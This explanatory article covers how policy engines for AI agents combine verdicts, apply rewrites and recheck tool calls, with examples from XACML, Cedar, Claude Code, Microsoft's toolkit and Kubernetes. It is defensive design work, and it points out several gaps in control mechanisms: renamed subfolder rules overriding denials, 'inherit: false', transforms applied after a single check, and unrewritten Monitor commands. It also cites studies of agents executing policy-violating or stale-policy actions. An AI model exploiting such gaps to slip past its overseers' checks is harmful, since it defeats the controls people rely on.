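# How policy engines for AI agents combine, rewrite and recheck decisions on tool calls

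## What happens between an agent's request and the tool's action

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It takes in a request, picks a tool, receives the result and continues. The model only produces text, so to send an email or delete a file it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the request. A policy engine evaluates a tool call against rules before the tool runs and returns a verdict on that call, for example to allow it, deny it, hold it for a person, or change it first.

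Several layers often act on the same tool call. A layer is anything that returns a verdict on the call or rewrites it, such as an organization's rule set, a filter for sensitive data, the user's own settings or a human approver. A verdict that was right when the engine returned it can be wrong when the tool runs, because another layer may have changed the call or conditions may have changed in the meantime.

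### An email to the finance team

Suppose an agent at a company has just put together a payment summary. It calls a tool named `send_email`, with the alias "finance-team" in the recipient field and a customer's account number in the body. One layer expands the alias into the addresses behind it, and one of those addresses belongs to an outside auditor. Another layer masks account numbers. Two rules apply:

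- Rule D (for data) forbids sending account numbers outside the company.
- Rule R (for recipients) forbids outside recipients who are not approved partners.

This example involves no attack. The user asked for the email, the mailing list is genuine, and both rules are sensible. The call as the model wrote it contains no outside address, so checking only the model's text gives no reason to stop it. Expanding the mailing list adds the auditor, and masking removes the account number, so the verdict depends on whether each rule runs before or after each rewrite. Rule R also depends on whether the auditor's firm is on the list of approved partners today, which the call doesn't show.

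### From proposal to execution

In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) give pseudocode for the whole path through a runtime they built, the software that drives the model's loop and its tools. The runtime sends the model its context and gets back either a final answer or one or more proposed tool calls. It converts each proposal to a standard form with an identifier, the tool's name, the decoded arguments, the registered capability that the name refers to, and metadata. Malformed proposals go back to the model with an error message. For the rest, a decision function takes the tool, the arguments, the runtime's current state and the active policy, and returns allow, prompt or deny. If the verdict is deny, the model gets a message, and if it is prompt, the host application asks for confirmation. The runtime collects the calls that pass in a list, executes them, cleans up the results and feeds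 those into the next round.

In that pseudocode, the runtime decides on every call in a batch before it executes any of them. If the model proposes three calls at once, the runtime judges the third against the state before the first two have run. An approved call also has to wait while a person reviews a later one in the batch.

The enforcement point is the code that intercepts the call and carries out the verdict. Agent Policy Specification's *Tool Call Policy*, a draft of an open standard, places the interception after the model has produced the call and before the tool executes. A policy there may inspect the tool's name, its arguments, the model's message that led to the call, and metadata about the agent and session. The enforcement point and the engine are often separate programs. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose engine, only answers queries, and the software that sent the query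 has to act on the answer. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* separates them in the same way. The engine's verdict therefore takes effect only if the enforcement point carries it out, and the rules have no effect on calls that reach the tool by another route.

The engine receives a snapshot, the record of the call, session and context that the host passes to it for one evaluation. Cedar, another policy language with its own engine, relies entirely on the application to supply every relevant detail about who is acting and on what. If the snapshot for the email doesn't record that one address is external, neither rule can match that fact, however carefully the rules are written.

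*Before the Tool Call* (2026) gives the evaluation step a compact formal shape:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

Here T is the tool call with its parameters and context, P is a "passport" that records the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and Π is the set of rules. D is the decision, which is allow, deny or escalate, and L is a signed log entry. Escalating holds the call until a person or another authority decides, and some products label this "ask" or "pending". The paper requires that the same inputs always give the same D, with no model in the evaluation path, though D may change if the context in T or a single rule in Π changes. The tool cannot run unless D is allow. The paper also requires a denial when the passport has expired or the rules are unavailable. This is called failing closed, which means that a broken check blocks the call, whereas a system that fails open lets the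 call through.

With several layers there are several verdicts, and a combining rule turns them into one. Anthropic documents the order for its Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the company's Claude models:

1. Hooks, which are pieces of code that a developer attaches, run first and can deny the call.
2. Deny rules block any call they match.
3. Ask rules send a matching call to the application for confirmation.
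4. The permission mode, a session-wide setting for how much the agent may do unprompted, can approve what is left.
5. Allow rules approve the calls they match.
6. A callback function in the developer's application decides anything still open, typically by asking a person.

Several steps have exceptions, but a hook that returns "allow" does not exempt a call from the deny and ask rules. Agentao can resolve the same pair of verdicts, one allow and one deny, the opposite way. After its hard safety checks and the denials specific to the current run, the first matching host rule determines the outcome, so a host rule that allows a call overrides a rule of the active mode that would deny it.

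Some verdicts change the call. A transform is a change that a layer makes to the arguments before the tool runs, such as expanding the alias or masking the account number. Agent Policy Specification's *Core Concepts* has a separate verdict for masking, "redact", and a general one, "transform", for other modifications. A change made to remove the reason for a denial, such as masking the account number to satisfy Rule D, is a remediation. The draft specification's definitions leave open whether a policy that passed the original arguments has to judge the new ones, which is a large part of what designers disagree about.

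An escalated call waits until a person approves or refuses it, which may take seconds or a whole weekend. The person decides on the call as it looked when the prompt appeared. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, someone who refuses a call can add a comment. According to Anthropic, the model receives the comment as the reason for the denial and keeps working, but a refusal in the main conversation without a comment stops the turn.

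The tool then runs with whatever arguments the enforcement point passes to it. Once it sends an email to the auditor, no later verdict can undo that.

### Why the engine stands outside the model

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) advises against relying only on the model's instructions to enforce rules like D and R wherever a hard mechanism is available, although this would be much simpler. It calls the approach "Pretty Please" enforcement. One reason to avoid it, Microsoft points out, is that a rule in the prompt shares a single stream of text with user input, retrieved documents and tool results, and an attacker may have written some of that text. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly argues for its own product that controls outside the agent's code are harder to bypass by manipulating the agent.

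Putting a policy in the model's prompt prevents most violations, but not all. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests that tempted it to break a policy while using a tool it had permission to use. Without the policy in its prompt, the model executed a violating call in 98.5% of these episodes. With the policy in its prompt, the figure fell to 14.8% (13.2% in scenarios unlike those that supplied the study's training data), but the model also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

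Moving the check outside the agent does not fix this by itself. Shang and colleagues also tested language models as separate guards, and those not trained in their framework let violations through in 10 to 33% of episodes. The guard they trained reduced this to about 8%. Comparing the guards with the agent that had the policy in its prompt is a little uneven, because that agent could revise its plans, while the guards judged fixed proposals from an agent that had never seen the policy. An external check written in ordinary code is not open to persuasion, because no sentence in a document can change the result of comparing an amount with a limit. However, many real policies exist only as prose, and someone has to encode them before code can enforce them.

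A second argument for an outside engine is that the agent may not see the facts that determine whether an action is allowed. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a simulated office whose tools returned business data without labels for sensitivity or status. In one case, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but the folder contains a planning document that only HR and management may see. The simulation also includes three contacts named John Chen: an active outside lawyer, an inactive outside lawyer, and an internal manager. Five current models carried out the forbidden action in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases, but this is hard to blame on bad judgment because they were never shown the deciding fact.

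An external check can have that fact only if someone supplies it. On the models' recorded actions, a filter that looked only at content reached 68.8% accuracy, while Wu and Gong's checker reached 93.0%. Their checker could consult the full record of people and documents, and it resolves the recipient of a `send_email` call before it judges the call. Wu and Gong built both the office and the checker, and they describe the conditions as favorable. A company with messy records would probably gain less accuracy, though some gain still seems likely.

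### What a verdict depends on

Open Policy Agent's documentation describes a decision as the result of evaluating an input against policies and data. For a tool call, the verdict therefore depends on the call's arguments, the facts about the world and the session, and the rules in force. The engine computes the verdict before the tool runs, and if any of these three has changed in between, the verdict is stale. A stale verdict may still be correct, because many changes don't affect the outcome. The system can check by re-evaluating, which means running the rule again on the call as it now stands.

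When a layer transforms a call's arguments, even a harmless translation between two names for the same thing can affect whether a rule matches. In Claude Code, a deny rule on the parameter value "opus" matches a call that uses that alias for a model but misses one that gives the model's full identifier, because the rule is compared with the literal input before any normalization. Conversely, a rule about outside addresses can't test the alias "finance-team" until another layer supplies an address for it.

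Some rules need no facts beyond the request. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a cap of 10 credits per transfer, which the engine can check from the amount alone. A limit on a shared budget also depends on earlier transfers, possibly by other agents. Other rules depend on what the agent has done in the session. In an example from Microsoft, a credential for the messaging service Slack is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Rules can also depend on approvals. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes how withdrawing an approval can invalidate an authorization that the system has already issued, even though the agent's general authority has not changed. For the email, the relevant facts include who is on the mailing list and which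 firms are approved partners, and people edit both without checking whether a call is in progress.

Rules change less often, but they do change while agents are working. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested agents that acted on a saved copy of a policy after the policy had changed. They committed an action that the new policy forbade in 120 of 240 evaluations, and performed none of the 120 actions that it authorized. The evaluations were designed to test policy changes, so the 50% rate doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. In Claude Code, a rule that a user adds mid-task takes effect from the model's next tool call.

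### Four positions

Designers have settled on four broad answers to the problem.

- The strictest verdict wins, and a denial is final. If Rule D denies the email, no other layer's approval and no later masking can revive that call.
- Rewrite the call first, then judge the rewritten call. Expansion and masking both finish before Rules D and R run, so the verdict concerns the email that would actually go out.
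- Refuse the call and let the agent propose a corrected one. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), for instance, a verifier blocks a faulty call, tells the agent which prerequisite is missing and leaves the environment untouched.
- Tie each verdict to the exact call and check again at execution. On this view an approval covers one set of arguments under stated conditions, and the enforcement point must reject it if those conditions no longer hold when the tool is about to act.

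Products combine these methods. Microsoft's sample code for its Agent Governance Toolkit uses a setting in which any denial overrides an approval, then runs the tool with sanitized arguments. Claude Code gives deny rules priority over allow rules. It also passes a person's reason for refusing back to the model, which can then try something else.

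## The strictest verdict wins and a denial is final

Several groups usually write rules for the same agent. For the finance email, the legal department might own Rule D, a purchasing team might own Rule R, and the employee who runs the agent might have personal settings. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the open standards consortium OASIS, lists information systems, human resources, legal and finance as departments that may each manage part of one company's policy.

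The main advantage of letting any one denial settle a disagreement among such groups is that a team can check its own guarantee by reading only its own rules. The legal department can read Rule D and conclude that no agent will email an account number outside the company, provided that every email passes through the engine and the snapshot contains the relevant facts. If another team's approval could override a denial, the legal department would also have to read every other team's rules, and reread them after each edit. A wrong denial is also often easier to fix than a wrong approval, since an employee can resend a wrongly blocked email but can't take back one that has reached the auditor.

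### Combining verdicts by taking the maximum

The position has a simple mathematical form. Put the verdicts in order of strictness:

allow < escalate < deny

The combined verdict is the maximum, meaning the strictest verdict that any layer returned. Writing a ∨ b for the stricter of two verdicts, the operation obeys three laws:

- It is commutative: a ∨ b = b ∨ a. Swapping two layers changes nothing.
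- It is associative: (a ∨ b) ∨ c = a ∨ (b ∨ c). A company can combine its own rules first and add the user's settings afterwards, or group them any other way.
- It is idempotent: a ∨ a = a. Loading the same rule twice has no effect.

All three hold because the maximum depends only on which verdicts occur, not on their order, grouping or number. They also imply that adding a layer cannot make the outcome less strict. Since a ∨ (a ∨ b) = (a ∨ a) ∨ b = a ∨ b, the combined verdict a ∨ b is at least as strict as a. Formally, "a denial is final" means that deny ∨ a = deny for every a.

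Because the strictest verdict wins and a denial is final, the engine can run layers in parallel and stop as soon as one of them denies the call. A denial also outranks an escalation, so nobody has to review a call that another rule would block.

The drawback is that wrongful denials add up. If ten layers each wrongly and independently deny 2% of legitimate calls, about 18% of legitimate calls fail. Real layers probably wrongly deny some of the same calls, which would make the total smaller, but adding a layer never reduces it. Extra layers also help stop real violations, because a forbidden call gets through only if every layer misses it.

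### One conflict under five combining rules

Suppose the finance team adds Rule A, which allows its agent to send payment summaries. An unmasked summary addressed to the auditor matches both Rule A and Rule D. Rule D applies to the whole company, comes first in the file and has priority 10. Rule A applies to one agent, comes second and has priority 50.

| Combining rule | Verdict | An edit that would reverse it |
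|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides: any denial wins | Deny | Remove or narrow Rule D |
| Permit-overrides: any approval wins | Allow | Remove or narrow Rule A |
| First match in the file wins | Deny | Move Rule A above Rule D |
| Highest priority number wins | Allow | Raise Rule D above 50 |
| Most specific scope wins | Allow | Write a denial for this agent with a priority above 50 |

The strictest-verdict rule is traditionally called deny-overrides. Of the five, only this one prevents the finance team from getting its email through by editing its own rule or moving that rule in the file. With priority numbers, each team can keep raising its rule's number above the other's.

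Permit-overrides also takes a maximum, but with the order reversed so that allow ranks highest. It obeys the same three laws, and adding a layer can only loosen the outcome. The algebra is therefore a reason to have one verdict that always wins, but it doesn't determine which one. The argument for deny depends on how much harm mistakes would do and which team needs a guarantee.

First match is associative and idempotent but not commutative, since reordering the rules in the file can change the verdict. Priority numbers make file order irrelevant as long as no two matching rules share a number, but a matching rule with higher priority can still override a denial.

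Strict denials make exceptions harder to write. Under deny-overrides, the finance team can't use its own file to add an exception to Rule D. The exception has to go into the denying rule, as in Rule R, which forbids outside recipients "who are not approved partners". This keeps the exception where the rule's owner can see it, but the finance team has to wait for the legal department to make the edit.

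### XACML and Cedar

The names in the table's first two rows come from XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, an older standard for deciding who may access what. *Combinators*, an August 2002 message to the OASIS XACML committee's mailing list, already contains wording for permit-overrides. The ACAL draft of February 2026, which applies XACML's model to formats other than XML, still offers deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable as standard choices. OASIS also lets users define their own.

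OASIS specifies deny-overrides for XACML 3.0 in pseudo-code. The engine evaluates the policies in any order and returns Deny as soon as one denies. If none denies and no errors occur, it returns Permit if at least one policy permitted the request and NotApplicable if no policy matched.

In XACML, a check that breaks returns Indeterminate, and version 3.0 also records whether the check could have returned Deny (D), Permit (P) or either (DP). Suppose one rule permits a request and another, which could only have denied it, breaks. The rules return Permit and Indeterminate{D}, but deny-overrides combines them into Indeterminate{DP}. Deny-overrides is therefore not a plain maximum, which would always return one of its inputs.

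The three laws survive all the same. *The Logic of XACML* (2011) arranges the six possible values for permit-overrides in a lattice, an ordering in which some values may be incomparable but any two have a least value above them both. The pseudo-code for deny-overrides fits a similar ordering, made of two chains that meet:

NotApplicable < Indeterminate{P} < Permit < Indeterminate{DP} < Deny

NotApplicable < Indeterminate{D} < Indeterminate{DP}

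Two results combine into the least value at or above both. Permit and Indeterminate{D} are incomparable, so they combine into Indeterminate{DP}, as the pseudo-code requires. This operation is commutative, associative and idempotent too.

Under XACML's deny-overrides, the order in which policies run cannot change the verdict, but it can change the obligations. These are operations that a policy requires the enforcement point to carry out along with the decision, such as writing a log entry. OASIS notes that the set of obligations is not deterministic, because the policies may run in any order. An engine that stops at the first Deny never collects the obligations of the policies it skipped. The standard therefore also has an ordered version of deny-overrides, which gives the same verdict but fixes the order of evaluation.

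Cedar's rule for combining policies is fixed. Each policy either permits or forbids requests, a single matching forbid policy overrides any number of matching permit policies, and Cedar denies any request that no policy permits.

### Claude Code, Agentao and Microsoft's toolkit

When pre-tool hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code return different verdicts on a call, the strictest one wins. The order from strictest to most lenient is deny, defer, ask, allow. All the hooks that match a call run in parallel, so a rule that depended on which one finished first could give different results on identical calls. A hook that ends with exit code 2 blocks the call even if it also printed "allow". A hook that ends normally and prints nothing does not approve the call, which continues to the usual permission checks.

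"Defer" pauses the run so that the program that launched Claude Code can collect an answer and resume later. It works only in non-interactive mode, and only when the model makes a single tool call in that turn. If the model makes several, Claude Code gives a warning, ignores the deferral and sends the call through the normal permission flow. So a team that needs a dependable block has to use "deny", even though "defer" ranks second.

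Claude Code checks the permission rules in a user's or company's settings in the same deny, ask, allow order as the Agent SDK, and the first matching rule applies. Because the order runs from strictest to least strict, this gives the same result as choosing the strictest verdict among all the matching rules. A hook's approval can't loosen these rules. Crosley adds in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook's denial holds even in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

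A ranking protects a denial only if the system has loaded the rule that produces it. Anthropic therefore merges hooks from different settings files instead of letting one file replace another. A user or project can add hooks but can't remove those an administrator has put in the managed settings, which keep running even if the user switches hooks off.

Jin and colleagues make only some denials final. These form a protected tier, which includes Agentao's hard safety checks, its denials for the current run and a ban on changes while the agent is in read-only mode. Their reason is that a broader allow rule should not override a restriction meant for one task. The host application can make exceptions to denials below that tier. Plugins can attach hooks that deny a call, turn an approval into a request for confirmation or add restrictions, all of which tighten the outcome. This seems a reasonable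 compromise, although someone has to decide which denials to protect.

In Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the strict rule is optional. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, requires every implementation to support all of the table's five combining rules except first match in the file. The default is highest priority, so a company that wants denials to be final has to select deny-overrides. In one of the draft's worked examples, an agent-level approval has priority 50 and a global denial has priority 10. Deny-overrides blocks the call, but under the default the approval would win. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* recommends deny-overrides as the safest choice for most enterprises.

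The toolkit also merges policy files from nested folders, and here Microsoft does try to make denials permanent. The engine collects the files from the root folder down to the folder where the action takes place. A rule in a subfolder can replace a parent rule of the same name if it declares an override, unless the parent rule is a denial. In the draft's example, the root file has a priority-200 rule called `no-delete` that denies deletions. A subfolder has a priority-300 rule of the same name that allows deletions and declares an override. The engine drops the subfolder's rule and keeps the denial.

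That protection depends on the rule's name. If the subfolder called its rule `dev-delete` instead, the rule would override the parent's denial, because the merge steps keep every rule with a unique name, sort the combined list by priority and apply the first match. `dev-delete` has priority 300 and the parent's denial has 200. A subfolder file can also declare `inherit: false`, which removes all parent policies from the chain. Elsewhere in the same draft, Microsoft states that a deny from any source blocks the action. That conflicts with the merge steps, and an implementer who follows those steps literally will let a subfolder undo a company-wide denial.

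### When no rule matches

A layer often has no rule that matches a call. "No match" should rank below allow in the strictness order, so that such a layer never changes another layer's verdict. If no layer has a matching rule, the engine needs a default. Products differ on that default, even when they agree that denials win.

Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes `strands-agt`, a package that connects Microsoft's toolkit to the Strands framework for building agents. The package checks deny policies first, then policies that "steer" the agent with guidance, then allow policies. ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* documents a library that collects every matching rule and takes the strictest verdict, regardless of the rules' priorities.

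| System | How it combines matches | Default when nothing matches |
|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents | Deny, then steer, then first allow | Deny |
| ai-tool-guard | Strictest of all matches | Allow |
| Microsoft's specification | Highest priority, unless configured otherwise | Allow, unless the policy file sets another default |
| Jin and colleagues' Agentao | Protected denials, then first match | Prompt if the tool requires confirmation, otherwise allow |
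| OASIS's XACML deny-overrides | Any denial wins | NotApplicable, left to the surrounding policy or the caller |

An allow rule's effect depends on the default. Strands Agents gives a sample rule that allows `send_email` while the session's call count is below five. Once the count reaches five, the rule no longer matches, and the default blocks the call because no other rule allows it. In a system that allows by default, the same rule would limit nothing. In ai-tool-guard's built-in rules, an allow rule only adds an entry to the log, because the call would have gone through without it.

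The claim that a new layer can only tighten the outcome also depends on the default. It holds when the default is allow, but when the default is deny, a new allow rule can permit a call that previously matched no rule. The guarantee is then only that no layer can undo another's explicit denial. Denying by default is probably still a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that can acquire new tools, because a tool that nobody has written a rule for stays unavailable.

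A default of deny is hard to reproduce with an ordinary rule. The ai-tool-guard project warns that its permissive default can let too much through and suggests a catch-all deny rule as one remedy. But in its engine any matching denial beats every approval, so the catch-all would also block approved tools unless it had a condition exempting them. OASIS's XACML standard avoids this problem by nesting a policy inside an outer rule called deny-unless-permit, which turns any result other than Permit into Deny. If the outer rule contains a single policy that uses deny-overrides, denials still beat approvals, and requests that match nothing are also denied.

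In Microsoft's priority-based engine, a broad rule can keep a default of deny from taking effect. The sample production policy in Microsoft's tutorial sets that default, but it also has a priority 50 rule that audits every call with a tool name. Auditing in this toolkit means permitting the call and logging it. The engine therefore permits any call to a named tool that the stricter rules above the audit rule don't block, and it never reaches the default for those calls. In the folder-level merge, the default comes from the most specific file, and the schema fills in "allow" where a file sets none. As Microsoft's draft is written, a subfolder file that doesn't mention a default can replace the root's "deny" with "allow".

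### A denial and a rewrite of the same call

A transform has no natural place in the strictness order. Suppose one layer masks the account number in the email and another escalates the email. If transform ranks between allow and escalate, an engine that applies only the strictest verdict drops the mask, and a person reviews and may approve the unmasked message. If transform ranks above escalate, the masked message goes out without review. Neither ranking has a person review the masked message, which is presumably what the two teams wanted.

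A transform is hard to rank among the other verdicts because it changes the call itself, while they set how freely the call may proceed. One solution is for each layer to return a verdict and, separately, an optional rewrite, so that the engine ranks only the verdicts and applies the strictest. Anthropic lists input modification beside the four ranked hook outcomes without giving it a rank. In Microsoft's specification, each interceptor in a chain returns yes or no and may also return modified arguments. Every interceptor must return yes for the call to proceed, but the specification has no rule for combining their modified arguments, and merging several rewrites is a separate problem. Strands Agents can rank its steer verdict between deny and allow because steering sends guidance to the agent and doesn't edit the arguments.

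Separating the two still doesn't settle what happens when one layer denies a call and another repairs it. If Rule D judges the finance email before masking, the maximum is deny and the email stays blocked, even though the masked version would have passed. Order matters again because a rewrite changes the verdicts the layers return, and the three laws only describe how to combine verdicts once the engine has them. The maximum is computed from the verdicts alone, regardless of which version of the call each layer judged.

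Defenders of final denials can reply that a rule may deny a call because of the attempt itself and not only its payload, as many ordinary rules do. ai-tool-guard's examples include rules that block every deletion tool, reserve billing tools for administrators, and stop payments outside 09:00 to 17:00 UTC. No change to the arguments would satisfy any of them. An attempt can also be evidence about the agent. If an agent tries to send account numbers to a stranger, it may be following instructions that an attacker planted in a document, and masking the numbers would let it carry out the rest. Another of the library's examples requires approval for every tool after three failures in a session, which makes earlier trouble a reason for caution about later calls.

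The reply is convincing for those rules but much less so for the finance email. That example involves no attack, and the company installed the masking layer so that such messages could go out safely. Rule D concerns the contents of the message, which comply after masking, so keeping the denial in force would block a legitimate email without protecting any account number. A system could clear a denial after a fix only where the rule concerns the arguments. But "deny" looks the same whether it comes from Rule D or from a ban on the tool, so whoever writes the rules would have to label what each denial is about.

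## Rewrite the call first, then judge the rewritten call

In this approach, the engine finishes every rewrite before it judges the call against any rule. Rule D then applies only after the masking layer has finished, so nobody has to label it as a rule about contents.

This order can cause denials as well as prevent them. It keeps Rule D from pointlessly denying the finance email, but it also means Rule R checks the auditor's address and blocks the email if the auditor's firm is not an approved partner.

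If the model proposes a call x and the rewrites together turn it into f(x), the tool runs f(x). An engine that judges only x needs a guarantee that no rewrite can turn an acceptable call into a forbidden one. Even a routine rewrite, such as expanding a mailing list, can break that guarantee. An engine that judges f(x) doesn't need the guarantee, and it keeps working when a team adds or edits a rewriting layer.

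Rewriting the call first lets useful work get finished. The finance team wanted a payment summary, which is just as good without the account number. Blocking the email would take at least another round with the model, and possibly some of an employee's time.

Some rewrites only make a call easier to judge. Claude Code expands relative file paths and the home-directory shorthand `~` before any hook runs. Anthropic explains that this stops anyone from getting around a path rule by spelling the path differently. A sample policy in the draft Agent Policy Specification is less safe. It resolves the path and denies file writes outside `/workspace/output`, but the tool still receives the original string. If the policy and the tool run from different working directories, that string can refer to two different files. Passing the resolved path to the tool would prevent this.

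### Edit automata

The theory behind this position comes from research on monitoring ordinary programs. Fred Schneider described monitors, later named truncation automata, that watch a program's actions one at a time and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) explains that a monitor that can only terminate a program is limited to enforcing safety properties, policies of the form "this bad thing never happens". The monitors in *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) can also suppress a single action while the program continues, or insert actions that the program never attempted.

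Riganelli and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, define an edit automaton by a set of actions Σ, a set of states Q, a starting state q₀ and a transition function:

δ: Q × Σ → Q × Σ*

The function takes the current state and the action that the program is attempting. It returns a new state and a finite sequence of actions to carry out, which may be empty. If the program attempts action a, the automaton has these options:

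- Output a, which leaves the program's behavior unchanged.
- Output nothing, which suppresses a.
- Output b and then a, which inserts b, for instance a log entry.
- Output b alone, which suppresses a and puts b in its place.

A transform is the last of these, where a is the email containing the account number and b is the masked email. A denied tool call is more like suppression than truncation, because the agent usually keeps working.

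The states give the automaton a memory, so it can treat the same email differently depending on what the agent did earlier. Suppose it starts in q₀, where it passes emails through unchanged. When the agent opens a customer's file, the automaton outputs that action unchanged but moves to q₁, where it replaces every outgoing email with a masked version.

Ligatti and his co-authors judged such monitors by two conditions: soundness, which requires that the actions a monitor outputs always obey the policy, and transparency, which requires that the monitor preserve the behavior of a program that already obeys it. The rule of judging a call last, like soundness, concerns the output. A researcher can prove in advance that a single automaton with a fixed design is sound. A company with rewriting layers from five teams probably won't have such a proof, but it can check the final call instead.

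Neither condition limits what the monitor does to a program that breaks the policy. A monitor that replaced every forbidden email with the word "Hello" would be both sound and transparent. The theory therefore supports the claim that rewriting can enforce a policy, but doesn't show that the result will be useful to the sender.

In Schneider's and Ligatti's models, the automaton both specifies the policy and enforces it. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) separates the two by expressing the policy in its own logic. A similar separation is useful to engineers because a compliance team can read a rule about acceptable emails without reading the code that repairs unacceptable ones.

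### How Kubernetes orders its checks

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across many machines, applies that separation to requests. Each request to create or change something in a Kubernetes cluster describes an object, such as a group of containers (packaged programs) to run. The server first identifies the sender and checks the sender's permissions. It then puts the request through admission control:

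1. The server calls the mutating webhooks, which are external services that may change the object. It calls them one after another, and each receives the object as the previous one left it.
2. If a later webhook changed the object, the server may call an earlier one again. It does this only for webhooks whose owners have set the reinvocation policy to "IfNeeded". The default is "Never".
3. The server checks the object's structure against a schema.
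4. The server calls the validating webhooks, which may accept or reject the object but can't change it. They run in parallel, since none of them can affect what another one sees.
5. If every check passes, the server stores the object. A rejection in either phase ends the request.

Suppose one mutating webhook gives every container a memory limit, and another adds a container that collects logs. If the limit webhook runs first, the logging container has no limit. With reinvocation switched on, the server calls the limit webhook again, and the webhook adds the missing limit. A validating webhook can then reject any object that still has a container without a limit.

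Calling a webhook twice is only safe if the second call does no harm. Kubernetes therefore recommends making mutating webhooks idempotent, meaning that m(m(x)) = m(x). But a combination of idempotent webhooks may not be idempotent. For example, one email layer might append a legal disclaimer unless the text already ends with one, while another appends a signature unless the text already ends with one. Each is idempotent on its own, but if they take turns until neither has anything to change, the email grows forever.

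Kubernetes does not promise to repeat the mutating phase until the object stops changing, because that could loop forever. A webhook that asked for reinvocation may therefore miss a late change. The validating phase is guaranteed to check the final object, because nothing can mutate the object after that phase begins. An agent's policy engine could copy this arrangement fairly directly, with alias expansion and masking in the mutating phase and Rules D and R in the validating phase.

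### Transforms in the Agent Control Specification

Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) on June 2, 2026. It defines eight intervention points at which the host program requests a verdict: at the start of a session, when a request comes in, before and after each model call and each tool call, before the final output, and at shutdown. In Microsoft's original design, a policy could return allow, warn, deny or escalate. Warn lets the action proceed but records or displays a warning. Redactions were separate "effects" that the host applied along with the verdict. The version in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit drops effects and adds transform as a fifth verdict.

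That change makes it harder to combine a rewrite with a human review. In the toolkit's version, a verdict can include a rewrite only if the decision is "transform", so one verdict can't both mask the finance email and escalate it. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification Python SDK*, if a person approves an escalated call, the SDK applies no transform and the tool runs with the original arguments. A team that wants someone to approve the masked email has to handle the masking and the approval in separate steps.

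The most important question for this position is whether the engine judges a transformed call again. The SDK's tool wrapper sends the arguments through the `pre_tool_call` point, runs the tool with the transformed arguments, and sends the result through `post_tool_call`. In the overview in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the host likewise replaces the original value with the transformed one. Neither describes a second evaluation before the tool runs, and the check at `post_tool_call` comes too late to stop an email from being sent. However, Microsoft names a separate file, `SPECIFICATION.md`, as the authoritative contract, so a developer should check it for a stricter requirement before relying on a single evaluation.

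Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* has an email policy that denies any email to an address ending in `@example.net`. Suppose a developer adds a transform that expands the alias "partners" into several such addresses. In a single pass, the denial rule checks the alias and finds no match, the transform then replaces the alias with those addresses, and the host sends the email.

A host can add the missing check itself by submitting the transformed call as a new request and running the tool only if ACS returns allow. This works because ACS keeps no memory between evaluations. The tutorial's masking rule would not apply again on the second pass, since the masked text no longer contains the string "TRACK-" that triggers it.

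Another option is to rewrite the model's response at the point after the model call, before the host acts on it, and then judge the tool call at the point before it runs. This should reproduce the order Kubernetes uses, as long as the host builds the tool call from the transformed response.

#### When one call meets both conditions

Microsoft wrote the tutorial's policy in Rego, the rule language of Open Policy Agent. One definition of `verdict` denies emails to external recipients, another masks the body of any email that contains a tracking token, and a default allows everything else. Each of the tutorial's three sample calls meets at most one of the two conditions. An email to `partner@example.net` with "TRACK-123" in its body meets both, and the policy gives neither definition priority.

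A Rego rule of this type can have only one value at a time, so Open Policy Agent reports a conflict error when two definitions produce different values. ACS converts a failed policy evaluation into a denial, so it should block the email, but the recorded reason would be a runtime error instead of the policy's own reason, `external_recipient_blocked`. The denial is correct more or less by accident, and whoever reads the log will probably look for a bug.

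Two transforms would conflict in the same way. If the company added a definition that masks account numbers, an internal email with both a tracking token and an account number would produce two different verdicts. ACS would deny the email, even though either definition alone would let it through. The policy author can avoid this by joining the definitions with Rego's `else`, which puts them in order, or by writing one rule that applies all the masks. The author has to do this because ACS binds only one policy to each intervention point.

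### Other agent systems

The draft Agent Policy Specification permits allow, deny and audit on a tool call, as well as its two rewriting verdicts, redact and transform. Having redact as a separate decision helps with merging when several layers rewrite the same text.

In Claude Code, a hook rewrites a call by returning a field called `updatedInput`. The hooks for a call run in parallel, so each one receives the original call. If one hook masks account numbers and another denies emails that contain them, the second hook still receives the unmasked number, and its denial takes precedence. To judge the masked email, a team has to mask and check it inside one hook, or leave the check to a later layer. In auto mode, where a separate reviewer can approve calls in place of the user, Claude Code may deny a call because a hook rewrote it after the review.

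A rewrite can also fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code runs a hook written for its shell tool, Bash, on shell commands that the model starts through another tool, Monitor. The hook can deny those commands or ask for confirmation, but it can't rewrite them, because its `updatedInput` has no effect. A hook that removes passwords from shell commands would therefore run on a Monitor command and leave the password in place. This is a good argument for judging last, because a later check that covers Monitor would find a password that a system relying only on masking would miss.

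### Merging several rewrites

Strands Agents' *strands.interventions.actions* describes the simplest arrangement, in which the call passes through handlers in order. A transform edits the call in place, and later handlers receive the edited version. A denial ends the process before the remaining handlers run. The developer therefore gets a repaired call by placing the masking handler before Rule D, or a final denial by placing it after.

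Joch's *Policy Engine* describes an engine that can consult several independent judges, such as one from the security team and one from the platform team. Any denial blocks the call, and the engine merges the judges' modifications in the order the operator declared.

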